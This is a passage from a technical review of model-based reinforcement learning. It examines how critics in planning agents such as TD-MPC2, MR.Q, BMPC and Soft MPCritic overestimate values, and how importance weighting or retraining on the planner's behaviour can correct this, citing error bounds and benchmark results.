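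Looking two steps ahead from the start would also solve this particular problem, since the planner would compare totals of 6, 4 and 3. But a longer horizon only moves the difficulty to a later step, because the planner still relies on the critic where its plan ends.

### How far the errors could grow

Lin and colleagues prove two bounds for agents that plan while they learn. Both divide training into rounds, numbered $k$. In each round, the agent estimates the learned policy's values and then improves the policy. The first bound limits how far the planner's value, $V^{\text{plan}}_k$, can remain below the best possible value, $V^*$, in the long run:

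$$\limsup_{k\to\infty} |V^* - V^{\text{plan}}_k| \;\le\; \limsup_{k\to\infty} \frac{2M_k + S_k + w E_k}{1-\gamma^H}, \qquad w = \frac{2\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the numerator contains one term for each source of error:

- $E_k$ is the critic's largest error, over all states, in estimating the learned policy's value.
- $S_k$ is the search error, meaning how far the planner's chosen sequence falls short of the best one.
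- $M_k$ is the effect of model error. It equals $\epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\gamma^t + \gamma^H H V_{\max}\right)$, where $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and actual next states, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

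If all three errors are zero, the planner is optimal. With realistic errors, the bound is far too loose to be informative. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 3$ and rewards are between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. The bound multiplies the critic's error by about 1.3 million, so it rules nothing out unless that error is below 0.00008 in every state. A model error of 0.01 alone adds almost 200 to the bound. TD-MPC2's model predicts a single next state, and in a deterministic simulator any wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

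The theory is more useful for comparing horizons. For a given error in estimating $V^*$, the worst-case loss is about 65 times the error for a three-step planner and 198 times for an agent that looks only one step ahead. Planning therefore makes the agent's behaviour less sensitive to errors in the critic, even if it also makes the critic worse.

The second bound concerns $\delta_k$, the largest gap between the planner's true value and the learned policy's, assuming that the planner is better:

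$$\delta_k \;\le\; \frac{2M_{k-1} + S_{k-1}}{1-\gamma^H} + u\,\delta_{k-1} + v\,E_{k-1}$$

$$u = \frac{1+\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}, \qquad v = \frac{2(\gamma+\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)}$$

The first term combines the previous round's model and search errors. The second carries over the previous gap, and the third adds the critic's error. Lin and colleagues argue that errors accumulate because a wider gap produces more out-of-distribution targets, which increase the critic's error and widen the gap again. The bound covers only part of this cycle because it takes the critic's error as given rather than deriving it from the gap.

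The bound is also very loose, so although it allows errors to accumulate, it does not show that they do. With the same numbers as before, it multiplies the previous gap by 66 and the previous critic error by about 13,200. Even with no errors, it would allow a gap of 1 to grow to 66 and then to about 4,400, although no gap can exceed 100. An agent with exact values and a perfect search would actually improve its learned policy in every round until the gap disappeared.

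The second bound predicts that error accumulates more slowly at longer horizons, since its multiplier on the previous gap falls from 199 at one step to 66 at three. One experiment offers some support. Lin and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 with horizons of one and three steps on a simulated humanoid running task. With the one-step planner, the critic's error grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With the three-step planner, it rose faster at first and then slowed. But this was a single task, and a longer horizon also changes the planner's behaviour in other ways.

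*Dream-MPC* compared the scores of trained TD-MPC2 agents when they planned and when their learned policy acted alone. Over eight DMControl tasks, the planner averaged 657 points and the policy 367. The difference was small on Acrobot Swingup (595 against 551), which has a single motor, and very large on Humanoid Walk (899 against 142). So on some tasks the critic's targets refer to a policy that behaves very differently from the planner collecting the data.

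### How much TD-MPC2 overestimates

Lin and colleagues measured overestimation by letting TD-MPC2's learned policy act alone from the start of an episode and comparing its average return with the critic's estimate. They used starting states because bootstrapped errors build up there. They found severe overestimation, especially on tasks with many action dimensions. On the humanoid running task, which has 61 action dimensions, the critic overestimated substantially with both the one-step and the three-step planner.

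The learned policy may earn very little on such tasks. On the humanoid running task, *Dream-MPC* measured a return of 8 for TD-MPC2's learned policy and 136 for its planner. Even a modest error in points would be large relative to a return of 8.

The mismatch is probably a major cause of the overestimation. When Lin and colleagues kept the learned policy close to the planner's recorded actions, overestimation fell significantly on all four tasks they checked.

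If errors enter through the target, using more recorded rewards in it might reduce them. Boyalakuntla and colleagues tried this in an agent that already used the same policy constraint. Their target sums three rewards before adding the critic's estimate, taking as many rewards as possible from recorded data and the rest from the world model. The critic's estimate can still make up most of the target, but a later fall or success affects earlier estimates sooner.

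The results were mixed. On a task where a humanoid balances on an unstable board, the longer target raised the average return from 186 to 387, with the agent's other new components unchanged. It also raised the success rate from zero to 19%, though one of the three runs succeeded in 50.9% of its test episodes. On a hurdles task, the full agent did better without the longer target, averaging 530 instead of 466. The longer target still mixes two policies, because its recorded rewards come from past planners and its final estimate comes from the current learned policy.

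### Adding a planner to MR.Q

Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally works without one. MR.Q learns a world model only to give its critic useful features, and its learned policy chooses every action. In the modified version, the planner chose the actions, but the critic's targets still used the learned policy. The researchers trained each version for a million steps, ten times per task.

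| Benchmark | MR.Q | MR.Q with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| DMControl | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 |

On Gym, a set of five simulated robots, scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and an older algorithm called TD3 gets 1. The other scores are returns divided by 1,000. The largest collapse was on Walker2d, a two-legged robot in Gym, where the return fell from 6,039 to 169.

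A poor world model doesn't explain the drop. On 17 tasks from Gym and DMControl, Chang and colleagues compared MR.Q's predictions with those of TD-MPC2. MR.Q predicted the next state more accurately on 13 tasks and the total value of a three-step plan more accurately on 11. But planning lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. The accuracy figures come from states and actions along the trained agents' own paths, so they are weak evidence of how accurately either model predicts the outcomes of candidates that a planner rejects.

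Chang and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to overestimation. They compared the critic's estimates with the return of whichever policy was acting, and found that adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. Scores fell on every task except Ant, a four-legged robot, which also had the least overestimation. Its return rose from 6,901 to 7,068, a difference small enough to be due to chance. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but it overestimated heavily on the five tasks where it did better without its planner.

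This pattern is suggestive, but part of it may come from how overestimation was measured. Chang and colleagues express overestimation as a percentage of the actual return, so any agent that fails for another reason will appear to overestimate more. And when a planner does worse than the learned policy would, a critic that is accurate about the learned policy will still overestimate the planner's return. The planner also chose the actions in the final tests, so the drop in score reflects both worse training data and bad choices during the test. Planning worked well in MRS.Q, a modified agent with more pessimistic value estimates, which is stronger evidence that overestimation is the cause.

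The results on humanoid tasks with hands are harder to explain this way. Planning raised the average and improved 8 of the 13 tasks in that average. The return rose from 44 to 272 for running and from 454 to 761 for standing, but fell from 775 to 680 for crawling. Without planning, MR.Q had barely learned to run, so a worse critic could do little harm there, while trying different actions could help a lot. Chang and colleagues note that a planner's choices vary enough during training to serve as exploration.

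### When planning corrects the critic

*Dream-MPC* provides evidence that this exploration can also improve the critic. The paper tracks TD-MPC2's value estimates during training on Dog Run, a task with a simulated running dog. The critic overestimated at first but underestimated by the end, and its errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had reported. Overestimation therefore does not always build up steadily, even on a task with many action dimensions.

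They also trained TD-MPC2 without its planner. The critic's errors were small relative to the agent's own returns, but the agent ran badly. This critic gave nearly the same low value to every episode from the stronger agent BMPC. A critic trained with the planner undervalued those episodes by much less and was quite accurate for the ones with lower returns.

*Dream-MPC* attributes the improvement to the planner's random samples. Most candidates do not come from the learned policy, so the planner can find good actions that the policy would never propose. Some of these actions may score well on their predicted rewards even if the critic undervalues the states that follow. Executing them gives the critic data from regions that it had undervalued or that were missing from its training data.

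The comparison does not isolate the effect of the random samples, because planning also changed everything else about the agent's training. Some of the apparent underestimation may be accurate, because the critic estimates the return its own learned policy would get from a given state. A policy that runs badly would get a lower return from there than BMPC did.

Planning can therefore correct some of an agent's errors while preserving others. It gives the critic data on better behaviour than the learned policy could produce, but may leave the learned policy's own actions untested. Random samples help test those actions only if the planner executes one of the samples. In the six-state example, the planner evaluates the move to X in every episode but never executes it.

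*Dream-MPC* also found that BMPC agents on Dog Run had lower returns in episodes with larger value errors. The rank correlation between error and return was −0.74 when the learned policy acted alone, −0.66 with the usual sampling planner and −0.59 with a planner that adjusts a few of the policy's proposals by gradient steps. Disagreement among the agent's five critics correlated more strongly with low returns, at −0.93, −0.88 and −0.80 respectively.

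The correlations may be weaker with planning because replanning at every step limits the damage from a bad estimate, as the experimenters suggest. But the correlations do not show that value errors caused the low returns. If the dog trips unexpectedly, its return falls, which also widens the gap between that return and the critic's estimate.

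## Correcting the critic with importance weights

Many of a planner's recorded actions do not resemble its current candidates, so importance weighting trains the critic more heavily on the ones that do. It needs no new data, only an estimate of how likely each recorded action is under the planner's proposal distribution and under the behaviour policy. The method works in problems with few dimensions, but the weights become extremely uneven for long plans with many action dimensions.

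### Fitting the critic where the planner uses it

Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the critic's squared training error on a state and action. Ordinary training minimises the average of $\ell$ over actions from the behaviour policy $\mu$. A planner needs the error to be low on actions from its proposal distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns one average into the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\ell(s,a)\right] = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\frac{q(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,\ell(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[w(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)\right], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{q(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

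The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. If the planner proposes an action 10% of the time and the behaviour policy took it 2% of the time, each record of that action counts five times.

Suppose an action is a single number $a$ with true value $2a - a^2$, which is highest at $a = 1$, and the critic can only be a straight line. The recorded actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-fitting line then has slope 2, so larger actions get higher scores. If the planner's proposals have the same spread but a mean of 2, the critic ranks most pairs of them in the wrong order. For example, it scores 2.5 (true value −1.25) above 1.5 (true value 0.75). With importance weights and enough data, the line instead fits the curve around $a = 2$ with slope −2, and it ranks these two actions correctly.

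Importance weights help only when the critic isn't flexible enough to fit the value function everywhere. They also don't change the training targets, so if a target contains an overestimate, a weighted critic learns that overestimate more accurately.

For a plan of $H$ actions starting from a recorded state $s_0$, the weight is a product of ratios, one per step:

$$w = \prod_{h=0}^{H-1} \frac{q_h(a_h|s_0)}{\mu(a_h|s_h)}$$

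The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of the importance weight, so they cancel. In TD-MPC2, this weight would multiply the critic's error at the state where a recorded three-step segment ends, because the planner uses the critic there. The critic scores the learned policy's action at that state, which adds one more ratio to the weight.

A planner predicts its end states with a learned model, so they can differ from the real ones. In *SAMBO-RL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) write the full importance ratio as a product of two parts, one for the model's errors and one for the difference between policies. In their review, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe a method that corrects for the model's errors, and note that multiplying many ratios can give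 high variance on long trajectories.

The behaviour policy's probabilities may also be unknown, since TD-MPC2's buffer mixes the actions of many past planners. A classifier can estimate the ratio directly. If it learns from equal numbers of proposals and recorded actions, and outputs the probability $C$ that an action is a proposal, the estimated ratio is $C/(1-C)$. *SAMBO-RL* trains classifiers for this purpose, but adds the logarithms of the ratios to the reward instead of weighting the critic's errors.

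### Weights that do not correct the critic

The weights in MPPI, TD-MPC2's sampler, depend on the critic's scores, so an overrated candidate gets a larger weight. They do not correct the critic.

V-MPO, a training algorithm from Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), uses similar weights. It increases the probability of recorded actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated advantage, using only the better half of each batch. These weights are not density ratios either. Song and colleagues mention that V-trace, an existing correction method, could add importance weights for older data, but they used none in their experiments because their data came mostly from the current policy. V-MPO's good results are therefore not evidence for importance weighting. The Bellman-error penalty that Hallak and colleagues call an off-policy correction also doesn't use a density ratio.

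### How quickly the data run out

When a few records have very large weights, the fit depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size measures this. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, give it as

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$, because the average weight is 1. With equal weights, $n_e = n$.

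Suppose the recorded actions and the proposals are both Gaussian with the same variance, and the proposals' mean is half a standard deviation away. For a single number, this is a mild shift, and the two distributions overlap by about 80%. If $z$ is the recorded action in standard deviations from its mean, the weight is $e^{0.5z - 0.125}$ and the average of $w^2$ is $e^{0.25}$. With the same shift in each of $d$ action dimensions at each of $H$ steps, the averages multiply, and the effective fraction of the data is

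$$\frac{n_e}{n} = e^{-0.25\,dH}$$

| Action dimensions | Steps | Effective fraction | Records needed for an effective 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 4,500 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.011 | 90,000 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.00012 | 8.1 million |
| 36 | 3 | $2\cdot10^{-12}$ | $5\cdot10^{14}$ |

TD-MPC2's buffer holds up to a million transitions, which is enough for the first three rows. In the last row, the average weight is still 1, but half of the records have weights below 0.0000014. Small shifts in 108 numbers add up, so the average proposal is 5.2 standard deviations from the average record along the direction of the shift. Only about one record in ten million lies that far out.

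Proposals that are wider than the data make the weights less reliable even when both have the same mean. For Gaussian distributions, the average of $w^2$ over the data is infinite if the proposals' variance is at least twice that of the data. TD-MPC2's planner begins each decision with widely spread proposals, although real motors limit how extreme an action can be.

Importance weights can't help where the data contain no samples, because a weight can only multiply an error that training has measured. In the six-state example, the agent never moves from B to X, so there is no record of that move to weight. The theory requires $\mu$ to be positive wherever $q$ is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that language models always meet this condition, since they give every possible response some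 probability. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly be missing from a million samples.

### Capping and flattening the weights

The usual remedy is to truncate the weights, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, c)$ for some cap $c$. This lowers the variance but adds bias, because the critic is no longer fitted for the planner's proposals. In the example with 36 dimensions and three steps, a cap of $e$ (about 2.72) raises the effective fraction from $2\cdot10^{-12}$ to about 0.9%, or about 8,500 records out of a million. The weighted records are then centred only slightly more than halfway from the data to the proposals.

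Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that explains why capping the weights is attractive. Their bound on the extra error from limited data is proportional to the largest possible weight and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. Doubling the largest weight therefore requires about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

Alternatively, flattening raises every weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, this fits the critic for a distribution a fraction $\eta$ of the way from the data to the proposals. At $\eta = 0.2$, the effective fraction is 34%, but that distribution is only a fifth of the way to the proposals.

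Direct Q-function Optimization uses a cap of $e$. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, developed it to train language models on recorded answers to maths problems. The model that wrote the answers changes during training, so the answers gradually stop matching it. The weight is the probability of the whole answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. Training uses one loss for action values ($Q$) and another for state values ($V$), and Ji and colleagues tested the weights on each. These are the results for Gemma, a model with 7 billion parameters, when it always chose the most likely next word:

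| Weights | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| On both losses | 64.5% | 24.9% |
| On the $Q$ loss only | 63.5% | 22.3% |
| None on the $Q$ loss | 56.0–58.7% | 20.8–22.0% |
| Model before training | 39.7% | 17.0% |

The ranges include results from training with and without weights on the $V$ loss. Weighting the $Q$ loss added at least 4.8 points on GSM8K, which is a large gain given that the weights are capped. The cap limits how much a weight can increase an answer's influence but not how much it can reduce it, so the weights probably help mainly by discounting answers that the current model would no longer write.

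Besides determining where the values are accurate, these weights move the estimates towards the current model's values and away from the original model's, because the targets are the returns of complete answers. This addresses the problem of learning accurate values for the wrong policy. But the test didn't measure how well $Q$ ranks candidates, since the $Q$ function here is part of the language model, and the model wrote its answers without a planner.

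### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

If a large network fits all of its training data, importance weights have little effect because few errors remain to trade off between examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, with importance weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried. They found the same pattern in a language model that classified whether two sentences had the same meaning.

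Byrd and Lipton's explanation comes from earlier theory about simple linear networks. Once a classifier has every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Its boundary between the classes eventually settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. That position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on regularisation because nobody knows how much of it produces the right amount of weighting.

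Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain formally why the effect of importance weights fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

Byrd and Lipton tested only classifiers, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to critics. A critic that matched every target exactly would have zero loss under any weights, so the weights might have no effect on what it learns. But a critic's targets are noisy and keep changing as it learns, so it rarely fits them all.

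Weights have a clearer effect in small networks. In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2024) trained a network with just 10 hidden units to copy a planner that controls a power converter. They drew a million training inputs evenly from the whole operating range and gave more weight to those that resembled measurements from real use. The error on the real measurements fell by a third, while the error over the whole range rose by 10%. On the actual converter, the error in tracking the target voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.62 volts, close to the original planner's 0.59. The weighted network did worse with no load connected, a situation that had received little weight in training. The network imitates a planner's output and does not rank plans, but it shows the intended trade-off of weighting.

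### The closest tests

A direct test would be to train the same critic with and without weights for a planner's proposals, then compare the two versions' regret on the same candidate pools. Such experiments are very scarce, and none of the studies here ran one. Those studies weight either a critic used without a planner or another kind of learned score.

In *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020) weighted an ordinary critic's temporal-difference errors to favour records that resemble the current policy's behaviour. The weights are density ratios, which they estimated without knowing either density. Adding the weights to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, sped up learning on a set of simulated control tasks. Neither algorithm plans, so the critic was fitted for the learned policy's own actions, which are usually much closer to the data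 than a planner's samples.

#### Searching for superconductors

Fannjiang and Listgarten searched for materials that remain superconducting at high temperatures. Their search closely resembled a planner's, although the experiment had no critic or robot. Each search drew samples from a Gaussian distribution, scored them with a learned model and refitted the distribution to favour the high scorers. After every round, the weighted version also retrained the model on the same data, with more weight on materials that the search was now likely to propose. This version flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.2.

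Measuring new materials would have been too expensive, so the experimenters used predictions from a second model, trained on all 21,263 known materials, as the true values. The scoring model learned only from simulated data based on the worse 80% of those materials. The experimenters ran six search methods ten times each and looked at the 20% of candidates with the highest scores. The table gives the median true temperature of those candidates in kelvin and the rank correlation between scores and true values across all candidates.

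| Search method | Temperature, fixed model | Temperature, weighted | Correlation, fixed model | Correlation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 | 76.4 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| DbAS | 57.0 | 78.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Feedback | 49.2 | 64.2 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 | 50.2 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

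Every method found better materials with the weighted model. The cross-entropy method, which is most like TD-MPC2's planner, improved the most. Its correlation went from slightly negative to slightly positive, though that change could be due to chance.

Better ranking doesn't fully explain the gains. With reward-weighted regression, the materials improved by 28 kelvin even though the correlation fell. The correlations for the two versions of each search also come from different sets of candidates. The weighted model may have helped mainly by guiding the search to a better region. The experiment had no control that chose at random from the final candidates, so it doesn't show how much the final ranking added.

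In a simpler, one-dimensional problem, Fannjiang and Listgarten varied how much the data revealed about the best region. Weighting helped most when the data were moderately informative. It made little difference when they were very informative or almost uninformative, and on average it did no harm.

#### Retraining a reward model

Ackermann and colleagues applied importance weights to the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns to score complete responses from pairs in which a judge preferred one response to the other. Both responses come from the language model before its main training, so the reward model becomes less accurate as training changes how the language model writes. Each pair's weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response.

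The first test used the full weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled, while training with repeated weighted corrections came close to the best possible policy. Weighting should work on this kind of problem because it has few dimensions and the network is too small to fit everything.

In the main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, without collecting new labels. The win rate is the share of summaries that a separate, larger reward model scored above a reference summary. For Pythia 1B, a small language model, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% with the standard algorithm, PPO, to 73.6% with retraining. Larger models also improved, in single runs.

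However, the method also changes something else. PPO penalises a language model for moving too far from a reference model, normally the one it started from. Here the reference moved to the latest version each time the reward model was retrained. A single run of each variant separated some of these effects:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network | 60.0% |
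| PPO, moving the reference model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one weighted retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two weighted retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the reference model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.7 to 2.9 points in the main experiment.

The weights were also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight. Larger powers flatten the weights less, but the win rate did not steadily rise or fall as the power increased. It was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03.

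Retraining the reward model could help even with equal weights. A new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so the language model can't keep exploiting the old one's. The unweighted variants in the table all kept the original reward model, so comparing against them doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the weights.

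## Retraining the critic on the planner's behaviour

Unlike importance weighting, which changes how much each existing record counts, retraining adds new records collected while the planner chooses the actions. The term "retraining" often covers three different changes: adding the planner's trajectories to the data, making the critic estimate the planner's return instead of the learned policy's, and giving training targets to candidates that the planner rejected. Adding trajectories alone has had mixed results. The other two changes have worked better, but they need extra searches or an accurate model.

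### What each change corrects

The six-state example shows how the three differ. The critic overrates the move from B to X, scoring it 10, so the planner keeps going to B, then moves to Y and collects 4 instead of the 6 available from A.

- Adding the planner's trajectories does nothing here. All the data already come from the planner, which never moves to X.
- Estimating the planner's return solves the problem if the critic keeps one value per state. In B the planner would move to Y, so the target for B is 4. B's value falls to 4 and the planner goes to A.
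- Labelling rejected candidates also solves it. In B, the planner gives X a score of 3 before rejecting it. Using that 3 as a training target lowers the estimate for the move to X from 10 to 3. The learned policy then prefers Y, B's score falls to 4, and the planner goes to A.

Neither solution gives X its true value of 0. The planner's score of 3 was also too high, but it was low enough to rank X below Y.

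| Change | Corrects | Leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Add the planner's trajectories | Missing data on states the planner reaches | Values for the wrong policy, and errors on actions the planner never takes |
| Estimate the planner's return | Accurate values for a weaker policy | Errors on rejected candidates |
| Label rejected candidates | Missing comparisons between actions in one state | Errors in the model and critic that produced the labels |

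### New data without new targets

Chang and colleagues found that adding a planner to MR.Q caused overestimation. Their experiment changed the data but kept the learned policy's targets. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) had earlier found a related problem in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. Amortization here means training a network to reproduce a planner's choices, so that it can act without searching.

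Byravan and colleagues' hardest task required a simulated robot to move into thousands of different target poses. They tested a four-legged robot and a small humanoid with 20 degrees of freedom. A planner improved on actions sampled from the learned policy and controlled the robot about half the time. The robots got more reward with the planner's help, but the learned policy on its own did only about as well as one trained without a planner. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the planner's data differed too much from the policy's own behaviour.

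Adding a loss that made the policy imitate the recorded actions solved this. Agents trained with both planning and imitation learned fastest and performed best, whether or not they used the planner at the end. Imitation also helped agents trained without a planner, so copying the planner's better actions was only part of the benefit. On simpler walking tasks, the policy matched the planner without imitation.

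This is weak evidence about ranking, because the planner scored its ten-step plans with a known reward function and normally used no critic. Adding the critic's estimate to those scores made no significant difference on the pose tasks. A critic like TD-MPC2's estimates the value of the learned policy, and the study does show that data from a good planner may not improve that policy.

### Learning from searched play

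Board-game programs have long estimated the planner's return with little extra computation. In AlphaZero, tree search chooses the moves in the training games, and a value network learns to predict how those games end. The results already reflect the search's play, so computing the targets takes no further searches. MuZero does the same with a learned model. However, the result of a whole game is a noisy target, and older games reflect an older version of the search.

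In 2021, Hallak and colleagues added search to already trained Atari agents, which often made them worse. They also trained new agents that searched at every decision from the start of training. These new agents were versions of DQN, a simpler predecessor of Rainbow. Each trained for two days on the same hardware, so agents with deeper searches made fewer updates.

| Agent | Asteroids | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders | Video Pinball |
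|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, depth 1 | 2,093 | 385 | 1,644 | 675 | 229,129 |
| Search, depth 2 | 2,613 | 581 | 2,923 | 1,602 | 244,052 |
| Search, depth 3 | 4,794 | 420 | 3,498 | 2,132 | 442,347 |
| Search, depth 4 | 17,929 | 620 | 4,021 | 2,550 | 345,742 |
| DQN | 1,664 | 377 | 2,398 | 1,132 | 163,720 |
| Rainbow | 1,594 | 327 | 3,600 | 2,162 | 641,235 |

Agents that searched four steps ahead beat DQN in all five games and Rainbow in four. At depth 1, the searching agents still did worse than DQN in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The searching agents had an advantage because they looked ahead with the game emulator, while DQN and Rainbow had no model. Hallak and colleagues also tuned the form of the training target, so the scores don't separate the effect of new data from that of new targets.

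### The cost of asking the planner

A critic that learns from single steps needs an estimate of the planner's value at each recorded next state. The direct way to get one is to run the planner from that state. Chang and colleagues say this would take 256 searches per update with default settings. TD-MPC2's planner scores about three thousand sequences per search, so each update would require scoring nearly 800,000 sequences.

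#### BMPC

BMPC, the descendant of TD-MPC2 that *Dream-MPC* used for comparison, avoids most of these searches. It trains the learned policy to imitate the planner, then trains the critic to estimate the imitator's return. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, give the following procedure:

1. The planner chooses an action, taking some of its candidates from the learned policy. The replay buffer stores the transition and the planner's final Gaussian distribution for that action.
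2. Each update draws a batch of 256 samples and trains the world model as in TD-MPC2.
3. The critic, which estimates the value of a state, moves towards the target $R(z,\pi(z)) + \gamma V(z')$. Here $z'$ is the state that the model predicts after the learned policy's action.
4. The learned policy moves towards the action distributions stored with the batch.
5. After every tenth update, the planner searches again from 20 of the sampled states, using the latest networks. The new distributions replace the old ones in the buffer.

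Wang and colleagues call step 5 lazy reanalysis. On average, it repeats the search for two of the 256 samples in each update, or 0.8%. Earlier methods in the same family, which build on a technique from MuZero, repeat the search for at least 99% of samples and discard the results after one use.

On seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, BMPC needed about a quarter as many environment steps as TD-MPC2 to reach 90% of the final score. On Dog Walk, it reached a similar threshold in 0.87 hours, compared with 2.03 for TD-MPC2. On the easier Walker Walk, the times were almost the same (0.43 and 0.40 hours). The extra searches added 10–20% to training time, but BMPC's smaller networks largely offset this increase.

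The gains could have come from better candidates, since the imitating policy supplies some of them. To check, Wang and colleagues added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2 but left the critic's targets unchanged. On Dog Run and Humanoid Run, using the new policy to propose candidates, alone or with the original policy, did not improve the planner. Performance improved when the critic estimated the new policy's value, and improved further with the model-based target in step 3. This is good evidence that the choice of policy in the critic's target matters, at least on these two tasks.

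BMPC's critic still estimates the return of the imitator, not of the planner. The two scored nearly the same on the DMControl tasks, so the difference probably mattered little there. It would matter more on a task where a network could not copy the planner well. The target in step 3 also depends on the model's prediction for the learned policy's action. If that action is missing from the data, the target relies on the model's extrapolation instead of the critic's.

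#### Soft MPCritic

Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2026), in *Soft MPCritic*, compute every target with the planner but make each search cheap. Their method minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so lower values are better. To value a state, the planner samples $N$ plans and combines their total costs $J_n$, each of which includes the critic's estimate at the end. Without a correction for how the planner draws its samples, the formula is

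$$V(s) = -\lambda \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{-J_n/\lambda}\right)$$

This is a soft minimum. For example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, two plans with costs 1 and 2 give a value of 1.07, close to the lower cost.

Training then works like this:

1. The agent refines its current plan with a full-sized search and executes the first action.
2. It shifts the plan forward by one step and stores it in the replay buffer with the transition.
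3. For each sample in a training batch, a small search starts from the stored plan and refines it for the recorded next state.
4. The refined plan replaces the stored one, so the next search from that state starts from a better plan.
5. The search's value for the next state, discounted and added to the recorded cost, becomes the critic's target. The agent then updates the critic and the dynamics models.

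On a double-pendulum balancing task, the agent used 600 sampled plans to act and 60 to compute a target. With one round of sampling per target, it roughly matched SAC, an established method without a planner. One round was not enough when the searches for targets started from scratch. Three or five rounds could give similar performance but slowed training on a laptop from 124 environment steps per second to 61 or 40.

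The second task was to fly a simulated two-rotor drone in laps around obstacles. Without a critic, the planner could not reliably complete laps within the limits, even with a perfect model. With the learned critic, the planner succeeded within 200,000 steps, far sooner than SAC. The critic learned less well when the agent planned with a single learned model instead of four, because the model's errors affected both the targets and the plans.

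These tasks have one and two action dimensions, compared with 61 for the humanoid that TD-MPC2 struggled with. The results show that computing targets with the planner can be practical. They don't show how much it helps, because Banker and colleagues didn't test the same planner with a critic trained on a learned policy's value. The winner's curse can also affect these targets. If the critic underestimates the cost of one sampled plan, that plan dominates the soft minimum and makes the target too low.

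### Giving rejected candidates a target

BMPC and soft MPCritic store the planner's preferred actions but not its scores for the candidates it rejected. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) kept these scores because the critic would otherwise never train on an overrated action that the search avoids, as in the six-state example.

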